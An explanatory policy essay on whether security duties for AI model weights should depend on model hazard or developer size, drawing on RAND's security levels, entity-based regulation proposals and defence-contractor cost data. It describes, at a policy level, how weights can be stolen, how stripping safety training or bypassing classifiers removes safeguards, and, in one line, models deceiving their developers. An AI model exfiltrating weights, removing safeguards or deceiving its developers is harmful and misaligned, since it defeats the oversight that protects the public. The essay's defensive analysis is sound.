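# Should AI weight security duties depend on the model's capability or the developer's size?

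## Model weights, theft and the ways to set a security duty

Model weights are the numbers that encode what an artificial intelligence (AI) model has learned in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers. Some models can already give real help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, so governments and AI companies want whoever holds the weights to guard them against theft. A holder is anyone with a usable copy. The developer, the organisation that trained the model, may be only one of several holders.

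Strong security is expensive, so regulators have to decide how much to require of each developer. Size-based tiering sets the duty by the organisation's size, measured by something like revenue or research spending, and gives small developers reduced duties or none. Hazard-based tiering sets the duty by the harm a thief could do with the model, regardless of who holds it. The two approaches often lead to the same duty, because large firms have trained most of the capable models. They differ when a small firm has a dangerous model or a large firm has a harmless one.

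### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the American research organisation RAND (2024), set out the problem, and AI companies and later writers have adopted its vocabulary. Weights are the natural target because they embody the data, research and computing that make a model expensive. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs but needs computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). He also needs the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which he may be able to infer from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that a stolen weight file works at once, while a stolen training method is useful only to a group with the chips,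 data and engineers to apply it.

A developer whose model weights are stolen still has the original and may not notice the theft, and it cannot delete the copies that the thief makes or passes on. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. A security duty has no purpose for an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, because the developer cannot recall the public copies and guarding its own would achieve nothing.

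Someone who steals a model's weights does not get most of the safeguards in the commercial product. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security institute, distinguishes the model from the system around it, which includes the user interface, the safety filters and the setting in which people use it. Many of the protections against misuse belong to that system. In its 2025 report on its "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described classifiers, which are separate programs that read the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful information. They work only where the company runs them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the blocking classifiers did not run on traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people had access.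 A stolen copy would also lack these classifiers, and no company would be monitoring conversations or closing accounts.

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, which gives some protection even after the weights are stolen. But Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, pointed out that a thief can remove this safety training, and that the developer then has no control over who uses the model or for what.

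### Five attackers and five levels of protection

The security that model weights need depends on which attackers their holder expects to keep out. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defined a security level (SL1 to SL5) for each. A system at SL3, for example, should withstand attackers up to OC3. The budgets below are for a single operation.

| Level and attacker class | People and time | Budget up to | Typical attackers |
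|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 / OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 / OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working opportunistically |
| SL3 / OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 / OC4 | 100 specialists, one year, with state resources | $10 million | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
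| SL5 / OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, with state resources | $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND grouped employees with criminal syndicates in OC3 because it judged that defending against either takes a comparable investment. Employees have far less money than a syndicate, but they start with access.

RAND listed 38 ways to obtain weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and asked experts to rate how feasible each was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. It then assigned each defence to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it blocks. Eight of the methods were infeasible for OC1 to OC3 and feasible only for states, which is one reason the requirements increase so sharply after SL3.

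The levels differ most visibly in how a company stores its weights and treats its own staff. At SL2, the company keeps weights on servers and never on laptops, holds the encryption keys in a dedicated system and tracks copies across its network. This is largely good industry practice applied without gaps, and it does not address the threat from insiders. SL3 does so by letting staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult and by requiring more than one person to approve the most sensitive actions. It also requires two independent layers of security around the weights, while SL5 requires eight. At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside world except when they are in production use, and nobody may go near them unsupervised.

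RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Work on defining SL5 continues. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) cites US government specifications for rooms that hold classified intelligence and for shielding against stray electronic signals.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also describes its lists of measures as informational, and they are not a compliance standard. A law that simply required "SL4" would therefore leave much open to dispute.

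### Where the laboratories stand

No public audit has placed any company on the scale, so the evidence consists of outsiders' estimates and companies' own accounts. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry group working towards SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, a few had begun SL4, and some were much lower. She also said researchers sometimes still kept weights on laptops, which is not allowed under SL2.

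A year later the picture was somewhat better. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, judged the leading companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3, strong enough against criminals and insiders but not against states. It credits Anthropic with some measures at or near SL4, including allowing only approved programs to run and limiting how fast data can leave the network. Rate limits slow theft because a leading model's weights run to terabytes. At one megabyte a second, two terabytes would take about 23 days to get out. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether rate limits are worth their cost. The commentary also reports that in April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model. It does not report that the group took the weights.

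In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" but does not assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers. In May 2026 the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By its October 2026 update, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation reduces productivity, and it planned to move some systems that run models into isolation soon. It had left the matching physical security for later. Its target date for a broad round of security improvements is July 2027.

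Other companies' statements can be hard to compare with these. For example, Google DeepMind recommends security "generally aligned with" a given RAND level, a qualifier that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls vague. The company explains that the phrase refers to RAND's goals and principles, not its concrete measures. By any of these accounts, even the best-funded developers cannot yet count on keeping out a determined state. A duty above SL3 would therefore require something new from large firms as well as small ones.

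### The parts of a tiering rule

Any rule that sets stricter duties for some holders than for others must specify what triggers a duty, what the duty requires and which holders it covers. Arguments about tiering often conflate these, and two people who both favour "thresholds" may want quite different rules.

The trigger is the measurable fact that brings someone under the rule. Four are in use or on offer:

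- **Revenue** is what the organisation earns in a year, either in total or from AI alone. Some US state laws use it.
- **Research spending** is what the organisation lays out in a year on developing AI. It can catch a firm that has raised billions from investors and sold almost nothing.
- **Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, that went into training the model.
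- **Measured capability** is what the model turns out to be able to do when someone tests it for a defined dangerous ability. Companies' own safety policies rely on such capability thresholds, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* documents for twelve firms.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) brings all four into one proposal. It would cover developers whose models need more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but only if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The proposal leaves a capability threshold for later, in case the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls.

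Once the trigger is met, the developer's duty might be to reach a named security level, carry out a list of measures, or run a security programme and answer for it. Anthropic's proposal requires a programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise", which the developer must test regularly by simulated attack and whose details a government agency can demand. The proposal therefore combines a trigger based partly on size with a duty based on hazard. The choice of trigger matters more when the duty is more demanding. If the heavier tier requires only SL2, exempting small firms saves them little, since most of SL2 is ordinary good practice. If it requires SL4, exempting them saves them much more but leaves a large gap in protection.

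The remaining choice is whether the rule binds only developers or everyone who holds the weights. RAND says models need protection in five settings, including "on-premises deployment", where an organisation other than the developer runs the model on its own machines. If the rule covered only developers, the security of that copy would depend on whatever contract the two parties had signed. Anthropic's proposal goes partway towards covering every holder by extending security duties to independent evaluators and other third parties with privileged access that they could misuse.

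### Why training compute points both ways

Training compute is harder to classify than revenue and research spending, which describe an organisation, or measured capability, which describes a model. It looks like a measure of hazard because more compute has tended to produce more capable models. But compute also costs money, so a high threshold exempts every developer too small to afford a large training run. A legislator might choose 10^25 FLOP for either reason, and many probably have both in mind. Anthropic treats compute both ways in its text. It presents its thresholds as resting on what potentially dangerous models take to train, then contrasts a capability threshold with one based "simply on training costs".

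The reason for choosing the line matters when it needs revising. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of general performance halved about every eight months, though dangerous abilities may follow a different trend. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 1.25 × 10^24 in two years, and a model with that ability would fall well below the line. Someone who chose the line as a measure of hazard should therefore keep lowering it, while someone who chose it to protect small firms has no such reason and would want to raise it if start-ups became able to afford large training runs.

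Compute also doesn't reflect improvements made after the main training run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that cheap techniques applied to a finished model can greatly increase its abilities. Compute tracks wealth only for the organisation that trained the model. A ten-person firm running a licensed copy may hold a model that somebody else paid an enormous amount to train.

### Four holders

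Four hypothetical holders of model weights illustrate the disagreement. Two are large firms that each earn $5 billion a year from AI, and two are small firms that each have thirty employees and earn $20 million. One firm of each size holds a hazardous model, which would substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The other holds a harmless model that sharpens old photographs. Suppose everyone knows which models are hazardous, and a rule can impose either a full security duty, say SL3 or above, or a light one near SL1.

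| Holder | Size-based rule | Hazard-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Large firm with a hazardous model | Full duty | Full duty |
| Small firm with a hazardous model | Light duty | Full duty |
| Large firm with a harmless model | Full duty | Light duty |
| Small firm with a harmless model | Light duty | Light duty |

The rules give the same answer in the first and last rows and opposite answers in the middle two, but the stakes in those two rows are very unequal. If the large firm has to guard its photograph model like a state secret, it wastes some money, though not all of it, since the firm has commercial reasons to keep rivals from copying its work. If the small firm only lightly protects its hazardous model, a professional hacker with a few weeks and $10,000 may be able to steal it, and the consequences would fall mostly on people outside the firm. However, the full duty could cost the small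 firm more than it can afford, and it would then have to give up the model or entrust it to someone who can guard it.

The small firm may have trained the hazardous model itself, perhaps using methods that had become cheap, or it may be running a copy under licence from the large firm. If it is running a licensed copy, a rule that binds only developers does not apply to it, whether the rule is based on model capability or developer size.

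## The case for lighter duties on small developers

The usual reason for sparing small developers is cost, but another argument for basing duties on size would hold even if security were cheap. A legislature can identify the firms at the frontier, the leading edge of AI capability, more easily than it can identify dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) develop this view in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They want the main trigger for frontier regulation to be a fact about the developer, such as its research budget, rather than a fact about a model or its use. They write about frontier regulation in general, including the risk that models will deceive their own developers, so their argument needs some adapting before it can settle who must guard weights.

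### A threshold of $1 billion

Their sample statute covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development towards broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion threshold is illustrative. A legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on computing power, or require two conditions to be met. They estimate that five to ten US firms were producing frontier systems in 2025.

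Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open what a covered firm would have to do. Its duties might range from disclosing its riskiest activities to the licensing and constant inspection that nuclear plants face. They say they might disagree with each other about where in that range the law should fall.

The word "plans" is the most useful part of the sample wording for weight security, because it brings a firm that intends to spend $1 billion this year under the rule before it has trained anything. The firm can then build its defences before it has weights to protect. A spending trigger also applies even if no one has tested a model.

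### Why they would regulate the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin their case against model-based triggers with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Critics objected that computing would get cheaper and the threshold would soon cover ordinary models, so the sponsors added a second condition, a training cost of at least $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, the same month OpenAI released o1. Much of o1's improvement came from reinforcement learning (training by reward) and from the extra computing time it used while answering a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

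Even how to count training compute is open to dispute. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, and the law would have to specify whether that compute counts toward the second model's total. It would also need a rule for runs that fail halfway and restart. A harder case is a covered model that helps discover a design that needs less compute, which the developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a legislature could answer each of these questions, but they worry that US states would answer them differently, that firms would arrange their training to stay just under the threshold, and that regulators would have to audit training records in response.

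Training methods can shift within a year, while the list of companies that can spend $1 billion on AI research changes gradually, and a legislator with no technical background can follow it. The threshold will still need revising as budgets grow. The sample definition is also imprecise, because a large technology company could argue for years about which of its engineers work on broadly capable models. But courts and auditors have handled accounting disputes before.

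Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that some risks come from the organisation rather than any particular model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so poorly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own powerful models. The developer might also fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent this. They add that two models can be more dangerous together than apart, as when a highly capable agent with no knowledge of biological weapons is paired with a much weaker model that has learned some of the dangerous data. Both models could pass if a rule required each to be assessed separately.

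They think frontier AI is more like banking than medicine. US law regulates many financial firms as firms, with duties that vary by size, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. It regulates medicines one product at a time, because what a manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory does not usually make that pill more dangerous.

The last argument for lighter duties is that government has few people who understand frontier AI, and a rule that covers hundreds of companies leaves them little time for each one. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of seven American security regimes, gives two examples of the problem. The US health privacy law covers more than a million providers, insurers and related organisations, but the office that enforces it lost 30 percent of its investigators between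 2010 and 2023, and at one point had 60. In the federal programme that approves cloud services, delays led some agencies to use unapproved services. A regulator that oversaw five to ten firms could know each of them well.

### Evasion and the gap behind the frontier

A developer could try to avoid a spending threshold by splitting itself into several companies, each with a research budget below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that other areas of law already address this tactic. Courts can disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners, bankruptcy judges can pool the assets of related companies, and labour and banking law have tests for businesses under common control. They expect such tests to work especially well here because few companies can claim to be at the frontier and a sudden split would be obvious.

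That reply covers a firm that splits its budget among companies it still controls. It does not cover an unrelated firm that runs a licensed copy of the model, because the developer and the licensee have no common owner and the licensee may spend almost nothing on research. This can happen even when no one is trying to evade the rules.

Ball and Ramakrishnan find another objection "perhaps more concerning". Dangerous abilities might spread until models well behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons, and a rule for the largest developers would then miss much of the danger. They concede that their approach might not be enough in that case, but think it would still be necessary because the largest developers would keep producing risks nobody had seen before. A separate rule could cover the firms with dangerous models behind the frontier if there were a manageable number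 of them, but they doubt the number would stay manageable for long. Strict controls on possessing powerful models might then be needed, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer for how to regulate everything behind the frontier.

They make a smaller concession in a note, where they say it might be reasonable to cover a developer of any size whose model clearly shows certain highly dangerous abilities. They would draft such a trigger cautiously because experts disagree so much about what those abilities are, and they warn that it would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

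### How far the argument carries over to weight security

A holder's weight security depends on its network, buildings and staff, and it can weaken within hours if somebody opens the wrong port. Weight security resembles banking in this respect, so it makes sense to put the duty on the organisation as a whole. Securing a server achieves little if the firm neglects the accounts of the people who administer it. The case of the two models also supports an organisation-wide duty, since a thief who gets into the network may take both.

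The harm the thief can then do depends on the model. A stolen copy has the same abilities whether it came from a company with 5,000 employees or one with thirty, and the company cannot change them after the theft. That half of the problem is closer to the pharmaceutical case.

The point about organisations supports a firm-wide duty, but it gives no reason to exempt small firms. A thirty-person company also has employees who could copy the weights, and it is less likely to employ someone to detect this. Ball and Ramakrishnan recognise that a firm-wide duty need not depend on the firm's size. They describe a statute in which a model-based trigger, such as having trained at least one model above 10^26 FLOP, brings the developer's whole organisation under the rule, and they call it a possible step towards a trigger based fully on the firm. A size threshold suits algorithmic secrets better than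 weights, because the firms that spend most on research probably hold the most valuable secrets.

Research spending is also a poor guide to which developers hold hazardous models. Suppose a developer spends $1.2 billion in 2027, trains a hazardous model, and cuts its research budget to $300 million a year from 2028. Under the sample wording, the rule would stop applying to it at the start of 2029, even though it still had the same weights on its servers. A legislature could keep the duty in force for as long as the firm kept the weights, but the rule would then depend partly on the model. The definition of research leaves a similar gap. It counts only work on broadly capable models, so a company could spend heavily on a specialised model for biological design without getting any closer to the threshold, no matter how useful that model might be to a thief.

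The two kinds of regulation also have different purposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the main task of a frontier regime, at least for now, is to help the government and the public understand the risks. The largest developers are the right ones to study for this, since new abilities tend to appear there first, and a regulator can learn a great deal from eight firms without visiting a ninth. A security duty is meant to prevent theft, and if eight copies of a dangerous model are protected but a ninth is stolen, the thief still has the model.

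The argument about scarce regulators applies well to weight security, but it supports any narrow rule, not size-based tiering in particular. Few inspectors have the skills to check whether a company could withstand a criminal syndicate. A hazard-based rule that applied to a dozen holders of model weights would need no more of these inspectors than a spending threshold that applied to a dozen firms, although the spending threshold would make it easier to identify who is covered.

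The case for a size-based rule therefore depends largely on who holds the dangerous weights. If nearly all of them belong to firms above the threshold, the rule leaves little unprotected and is simpler to run. The exemption weakens security more as smaller holders get more copies, through licensing or cheaper training. Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate of five to ten frontier firms covers those building the most capable systems in 2025, not everyone with a usable copy.

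### What small defence contractors report

One argument for lighter duties is that much of the cost of security is fixed, so it weighs more heavily on small developers. Having one person watch the network day and night takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people at forty hours each before holidays and illness. In practice that means five people, who are a tiny share of the staff at a company of thousands but a sixth of the staff at a company of thirty. Someone must also write the security plan, and a plan for ten servers takes more than a hundredth of the work of a plan for a thousand.

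Small American defence contractors have dealt with government security rules for years, so their experience is a good test of this argument. Mitch and colleagues report that many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than fifty employees, describe the rules for classified information and contractor cybersecurity as significant barriers to entry. The firms often have no security staff of their own. After the initial expense, they must keep paying for upgrades, assessments, training and revised plans, and some have avoided defence work or given it up. Much of this evidence comes from a magazine article, a law firm's commentary and an industry task force paper, so it shows what firms and their advisers complain about but does not measure how many firms left the market because of the rules.

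The form of a security duty matters as well as its level, and a small developer might be better off with a plain list of required measures than with a flexible rule. A flexible rule states a goal and lets each organisation choose its own measures, but it also requires a risk assessment and a plan that an inspector will accept. Mitch and colleagues found that smaller health care providers struggled with this because they lacked expertise, whereas one security manager told them that the detailed rules for classified information were easier to understand and follow. Anthropic's proposed security programme, which is scaled to the consequences of a theft, is a flexible rule.

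Mitch and colleagues raise the possibility that overly stringent AI standards would favour well-resourced companies and keep smaller ones out of the market. How many companies this would affect depends on what triggers the duties. A start-up that builds its product on another company's model and accesses it over the internet would have no weights to guard. The burden would fall on the much smaller group of companies that train capable models or run their own copies. That group includes the firms most likely to compete with today's leaders, so the effect on competition could be out of proportion to the number of firms.

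### The Defense Department's estimates

The US government has published detailed estimates of what a tiered security rule costs firms of different sizes. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) checks whether contractors protect the sensitive unclassified information the government shares with them. Level 1 has 15 basic requirements and covers routine contract information. Level 2 has 110 and covers "controlled unclassified information", such as technical data that the government does not want circulated. Level 3 adds further controls for the most sensitive of that material (24, according to a Department of Defense summary). These levels are unrelated to RAND's SL1 to SL3.

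| Level and item | Small firm | Larger firm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1: self-assessment, each year | $5,977 | $4,042 |
| Level 2: self-assessment, over three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2: outside assessment, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Level 3: government assessment, over three years | $12,802 | $44,445 |
| Level 3: installing the extra controls, once | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
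| Level 3: running the extra controls, each year | $490,000 | $4.12 million |

The figures for Levels 1 and 2, including the $104,670 for a small firm at Level 2, cover only the cost of proving compliance. The Department of Defense left out the cost of the controls because earlier rules had already required contractors to have them, since 2016 for Level 1 and since the end of 2017 for Level 2.

That price is hardly lower for small firms, so the fixed-cost argument holds up well here. A small firm pays 89 percent of what a larger one pays for an outside assessment at Level 2, and at Level 1 it pays almost 50 percent more. Both firms spend about the same number of hours on a Level 1 assessment, but the department assumes that the small firm hires an outside provider at $260 an hour for the technical part, while the larger firm uses its own staff at under $100.

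The claim that strong security costs the same for everyone holds up less well at Level 3, where the figures include the controls. A small firm pays about an eighth of what a larger one does, both to install the controls and to run them, because the department assumes that small firms have simpler and less extensive computer systems to protect. These figures are expert estimates, not records of actual spending, and contractors had complained that the figures for an earlier version of the programme were too low. Still, the people who made the estimates expected costs to vary with a firm's size.

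A small holder of model weights might save in the same way, because it has fewer employees to vet, fewer machines on its network and probably fewer copies of the weights. Other costs would not depend on the company's size. A given model's weights take up the same space and need the same kind of chips to run, whoever holds them. A criminal syndicate can also use as much money and as many people to attack a small firm as a large one.

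The sources cited here contain no dollar estimate for reaching SL3 or above, although companies or agencies may well have made one. The CMMC figures are a poor substitute because they describe contractors who store documents, whereas an AI company has to keep its weights secure while running them for customers and letting researchers experiment with them. The higher levels also slow research, a loss that would not show up on a security invoice and that Anthropic set out to measure with its prototype isolated environments.

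### The same bill for two firms

In the earlier example, the large firm has $5 billion a year to spend and the small one has $20 million. Suppose, purely for illustration, that guarding a hazardous model costs either firm $10 million a year. That is 0.2 percent of the large firm's budget but 50 percent of the small firm's, so the small firm would very likely give up the model.

The result is less extreme if the cost falls with size, as the Defense Department expects at Level 3. Installing the controls, running them for three years and passing the assessment comes to about $33.5 million for a larger contractor and $4.2 million for a small one. Averaged over the three years, that is 0.22 percent of the large firm's budget each year and 7 percent of the small firm's. The small firm's share is still about thirty times as large, but a company might survive that expense, particularly if the model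 is its main asset.

This arithmetic supports relief for a firm with $20 million, but not a threshold of $1 billion. The sample statute would exempt a developer that spends $900 million a year on research, even though the same $10 million bill would take only 1.1 percent of its research budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a high threshold concentrates the regulator's attention and is easy to administer, and those reasons alone would have to justify exempting that developer.

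The cost of security is a weak reason to lighten the duties of a firm that paid for its own expensive training run. A developer that can find many tens of millions of dollars for training can probably find another $10 million to protect the model from theft. The firms with the best claim to relief are those that obtained a dangerous model cheaply, through a licence or an efficient training method. However, the budgets of these firms are also the least reliable guide to the harm a thief could do with the model.

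### Relief that leaves the standard alone

The Defense Department declined to lower its standard when contractors complained about cost and asked for flexibility for small businesses. It replied that information does not lose its value when it moves to a smaller company, and that protecting one document takes the same measures as protecting many. The security level a contractor must meet depends on the information. Whether a Level 2 contractor may assess itself or must pay an outside assessor depends on the information and the work, and the department states that company size is not a basis for that decision. A small business that cannot meet the requirements should not receive the information.

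An exemption for small firms would have removed about two-thirds of the contractors from the US defence department's cybersecurity programme. Faegre Drinker's *Department of Defense Publishes Final Rule to Implement and Enforce Cybersecurity Standards*, a law firm's summary, cites the department's estimate that the rule affects more than 337,000 contractors and subcontractors, of which nearly 230,000 are small. Some small firms also do more than routine work. The department's cost calculation for the programme's second year includes 45 small firms and five larger ones obtaining certification at Level 3, the highest level. A supporter of size-based tiering can fairly say that a similar exemption might do little damage in AI, because a handful of large firms led frontier development in 2025, but that argument holds only if development stays concentrated.

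Small contractors mostly got more time and a simpler programme. The Department of Defense cut the programme from five levels to three. A contractor that meets at least 80 percent of the Level 2 requirements, and whose gaps are permitted, can win a contract and has 180 days to fix the rest. Some commenters asked for 365 days, but the department refused. The department's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025) began putting the requirements into contracts on 10 November 2025, with a three-year phase-in. Friedman (2025), in *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements*, reports that the department meant this schedule to limit the financial impact, especially on small firms. A commenter asked for extra time for new bidders, who often worry about barriers to entry, but the department replied that the programme has no delayed start for them. Separately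 from the rule, the government offers small contractors free counselling and compliance training, as Mitch and colleagues note.

Most of these measures could work for weight security. Regulators could give small holders templates, training and a short list of requirements without lowering the level of protection. Extra time is riskier, because a contractor that fixes a gap on day 180 has met its obligation even if an intruder copied a hazardous model on day 90 and still has it. A legislature could limit the grace period to models that are not yet hazardous, or require the firm to leave the weights with a better-protected host until its own defences are ready.

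Lighter inspection would be the simplest way to cut small developers' costs. By the department's figures, a small firm that assesses itself at Level 2 saves about $67,000 over three years compared with one that must hire an outside assessor. But the department had previously relied on contractors to report their own compliance. According to Mitch and colleagues, when auditors examined a sample of contractors in 2019, they found that firms had not consistently implemented the required controls, and some lacked even multifactor authentication, the second check after a password.

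## The case for setting duties by the hazard of the model held

The Defense Department refused to lower its standard for small contractors because information keeps its value when it moves to a smaller company. The hazard-based view applies the same reasoning to model weights. What a thief can do with a stolen copy depends on the model's abilities and the computing power the thief can find, not on the victim's revenue. If the law is meant to prevent the harm a thief could do, two organisations with the same model should have to protect it equally well.

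American security rules already treat much sensitive information this way. As Mitch and colleagues describe, the government labels national security information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret by the damage its disclosure could cause. It sorts cloud services into low, moderate or high impact by the consequences of a breach.

### Who bears the cost of a theft

Mitch and colleagues argue that a company tends to spend too little on security when a breach would hurt the public more than the company. Chemical plants are one example, since more than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of one. Mitch and colleagues expect the public to also bear most of the harm from a stolen AI model, so developers have too little commercial reason to prevent the theft.

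This problem is worse for a small firm, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose that thieves have a 5 percent chance each year of stealing a hazardous model, that the theft would do $1 billion of harm to the public, and that $10 million a year of security would prevent it. The security is worth $50 million a year to the public. A large firm that would lose $500 million of business in the theft saves $25 million a year on average, so it would buy the security voluntarily. A small firm worth $60 million saves at most $3 million a year, so it would not. These figures are invented, and the small firm would still have to find the $10 million if the law required the security. But the example suggests that size-based tiering would remove the legal duty from the firms whose self-interest protects the public least.

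Mitch and colleagues sketch a compulsory regime for developers of high-risk models, with three tiers set by training compute:

| Training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP | A plan to withstand state attackers, regular audits and simulated attacks by government teams |
| 10^23 to 10^26 FLOP | A baseline list of controls and a yearly audit |
| Below 10^23 FLOP | Registration, the baseline controls and self-certification |

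The developer's size affects only the punishment. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million but be capped at, for example, 2 percent of annual revenue. For a firm with $20 million in annual revenue, the cap would be $400,000. Security costs $10 million a year in the example, so paying the fine would be cheaper. The regulator could also suspend the firm's training or deployment, which is a stronger threat, but the weights would still be on the firm's servers.

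California's expert working group on frontier AI also preferred thresholds based on the model to thresholds based on the developer. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cautioned against using developer properties such as number of employees, because these could overlook important companies. They thought training compute might be the most attractive option, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). However, the report covered frontier regulation in general, and headcount is a cruder measure than the research budget that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose.

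Mitch and colleagues accept that training compute is only a proxy. A capability trigger is more direct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's promise to adopt measures from RAND's study once it sees evidence that its models are proficient at the threats its policy covers. The promise does not depend on the company's revenue. However, the evaluators gave the developer no credit for quantitative security thresholds, because a pledge to make theft "extremely difficult" does not set a level that anyone can check.

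### Holders who trained nothing

If the harm from a theft depends on which model is stolen, the security duty should apply to everyone who holds a copy. A model's weights may be on the servers of a cloud company that runs them for customers, a business that licenses them, an outside evaluator or a government agency. None of these organisations trained the model, but a thief who copies the weights from any of them gets the same capabilities as one who copies them from the developer.

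According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, stolen weights pose similar risks to weights that a developer has chosen to publish, but closed models are on average more capable than open ones. A thief also faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that encourages leading companies to deploy their models safely. These points apply equally when the thief takes the weights from a licensee.

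The leaks that RAND counted show that weights can leak through outside holders. Meta was giving its model to approved researchers when a copy appeared on a public forum, and Mistral's chief executive blamed its leak on an employee of an early customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is consistent with the leaks, because someone who has been given the weights can leak them without stealing them.

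Different rules can apply to different copies of the same model. Mitch and colleagues note that US federal agencies use several leading models through government-approved cloud services. This lets a developer supply the government without applying all federal controls to its own development environment. A federal standard may therefore protect the copy in the cloud, while only company policy protects the copy on the research network. A rule based on the model's hazard would apply the same standard to both.

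The rule would cover outside evaluators and business customers only if they held the weights. Some small organisations could avoid the duty by using the model remotely. However, remote access may not suit an evaluator that needs to examine the weights or an agency that cannot send data outside its own systems.

Regulators could check outside holders before they receive a copy. In *Policy Approaches* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA listed licences for firms that are to receive weights as one of several ways to restrict access to powerful models, but it did not design a scheme. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a stricter arrangement, in which the weights stay in the data centre where the developer trained the model and perhaps a few others. This is meant to let the parties to an agreement monitor everything the model does, which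 requires monitoring every running copy. Each party would also need to verify that the other's security could stop insiders.

Another possibility is to build weight protection into the hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes devices that would do this, including at sensitive national security sites where current secure processors may not be strong enough. A small licensee with such a device might need fewer security staff, because the developer or manufacturer would have done part of the security work.

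### What a theft adds to what is already public

A thief gains little by stealing a model if he can download an equally capable one. The hazard of a stolen copy is therefore the additional harm he could do with it, compared with the best public model. If duties depended on the total harm he could do with the copy, a company would have to guard a dangerous model even after anyone could download its equal.

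On this definition, a security duty can lapse once a sufficiently capable open-weight model exists. The best recent estimates suggest that this often takes only months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of general capability. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on this index. The gap in scores was eight points, about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months.

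The lag is longer for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the leading open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. These estimates may be too short. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it warns that its data are imperfect.

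Suppose a developer releases a hazardous model on 1 January 2027. If open-weight models lag by four months, one would match its general capability by about 1 May. If the true lag is nearly twice as long, that would happen in late August. For hacking, a lag of six to seven months gives a date between 1 July and 1 August, before any correction. The developer also needs to protect the weights while it tests the model before release, so the weights need protection for longer than the lag.

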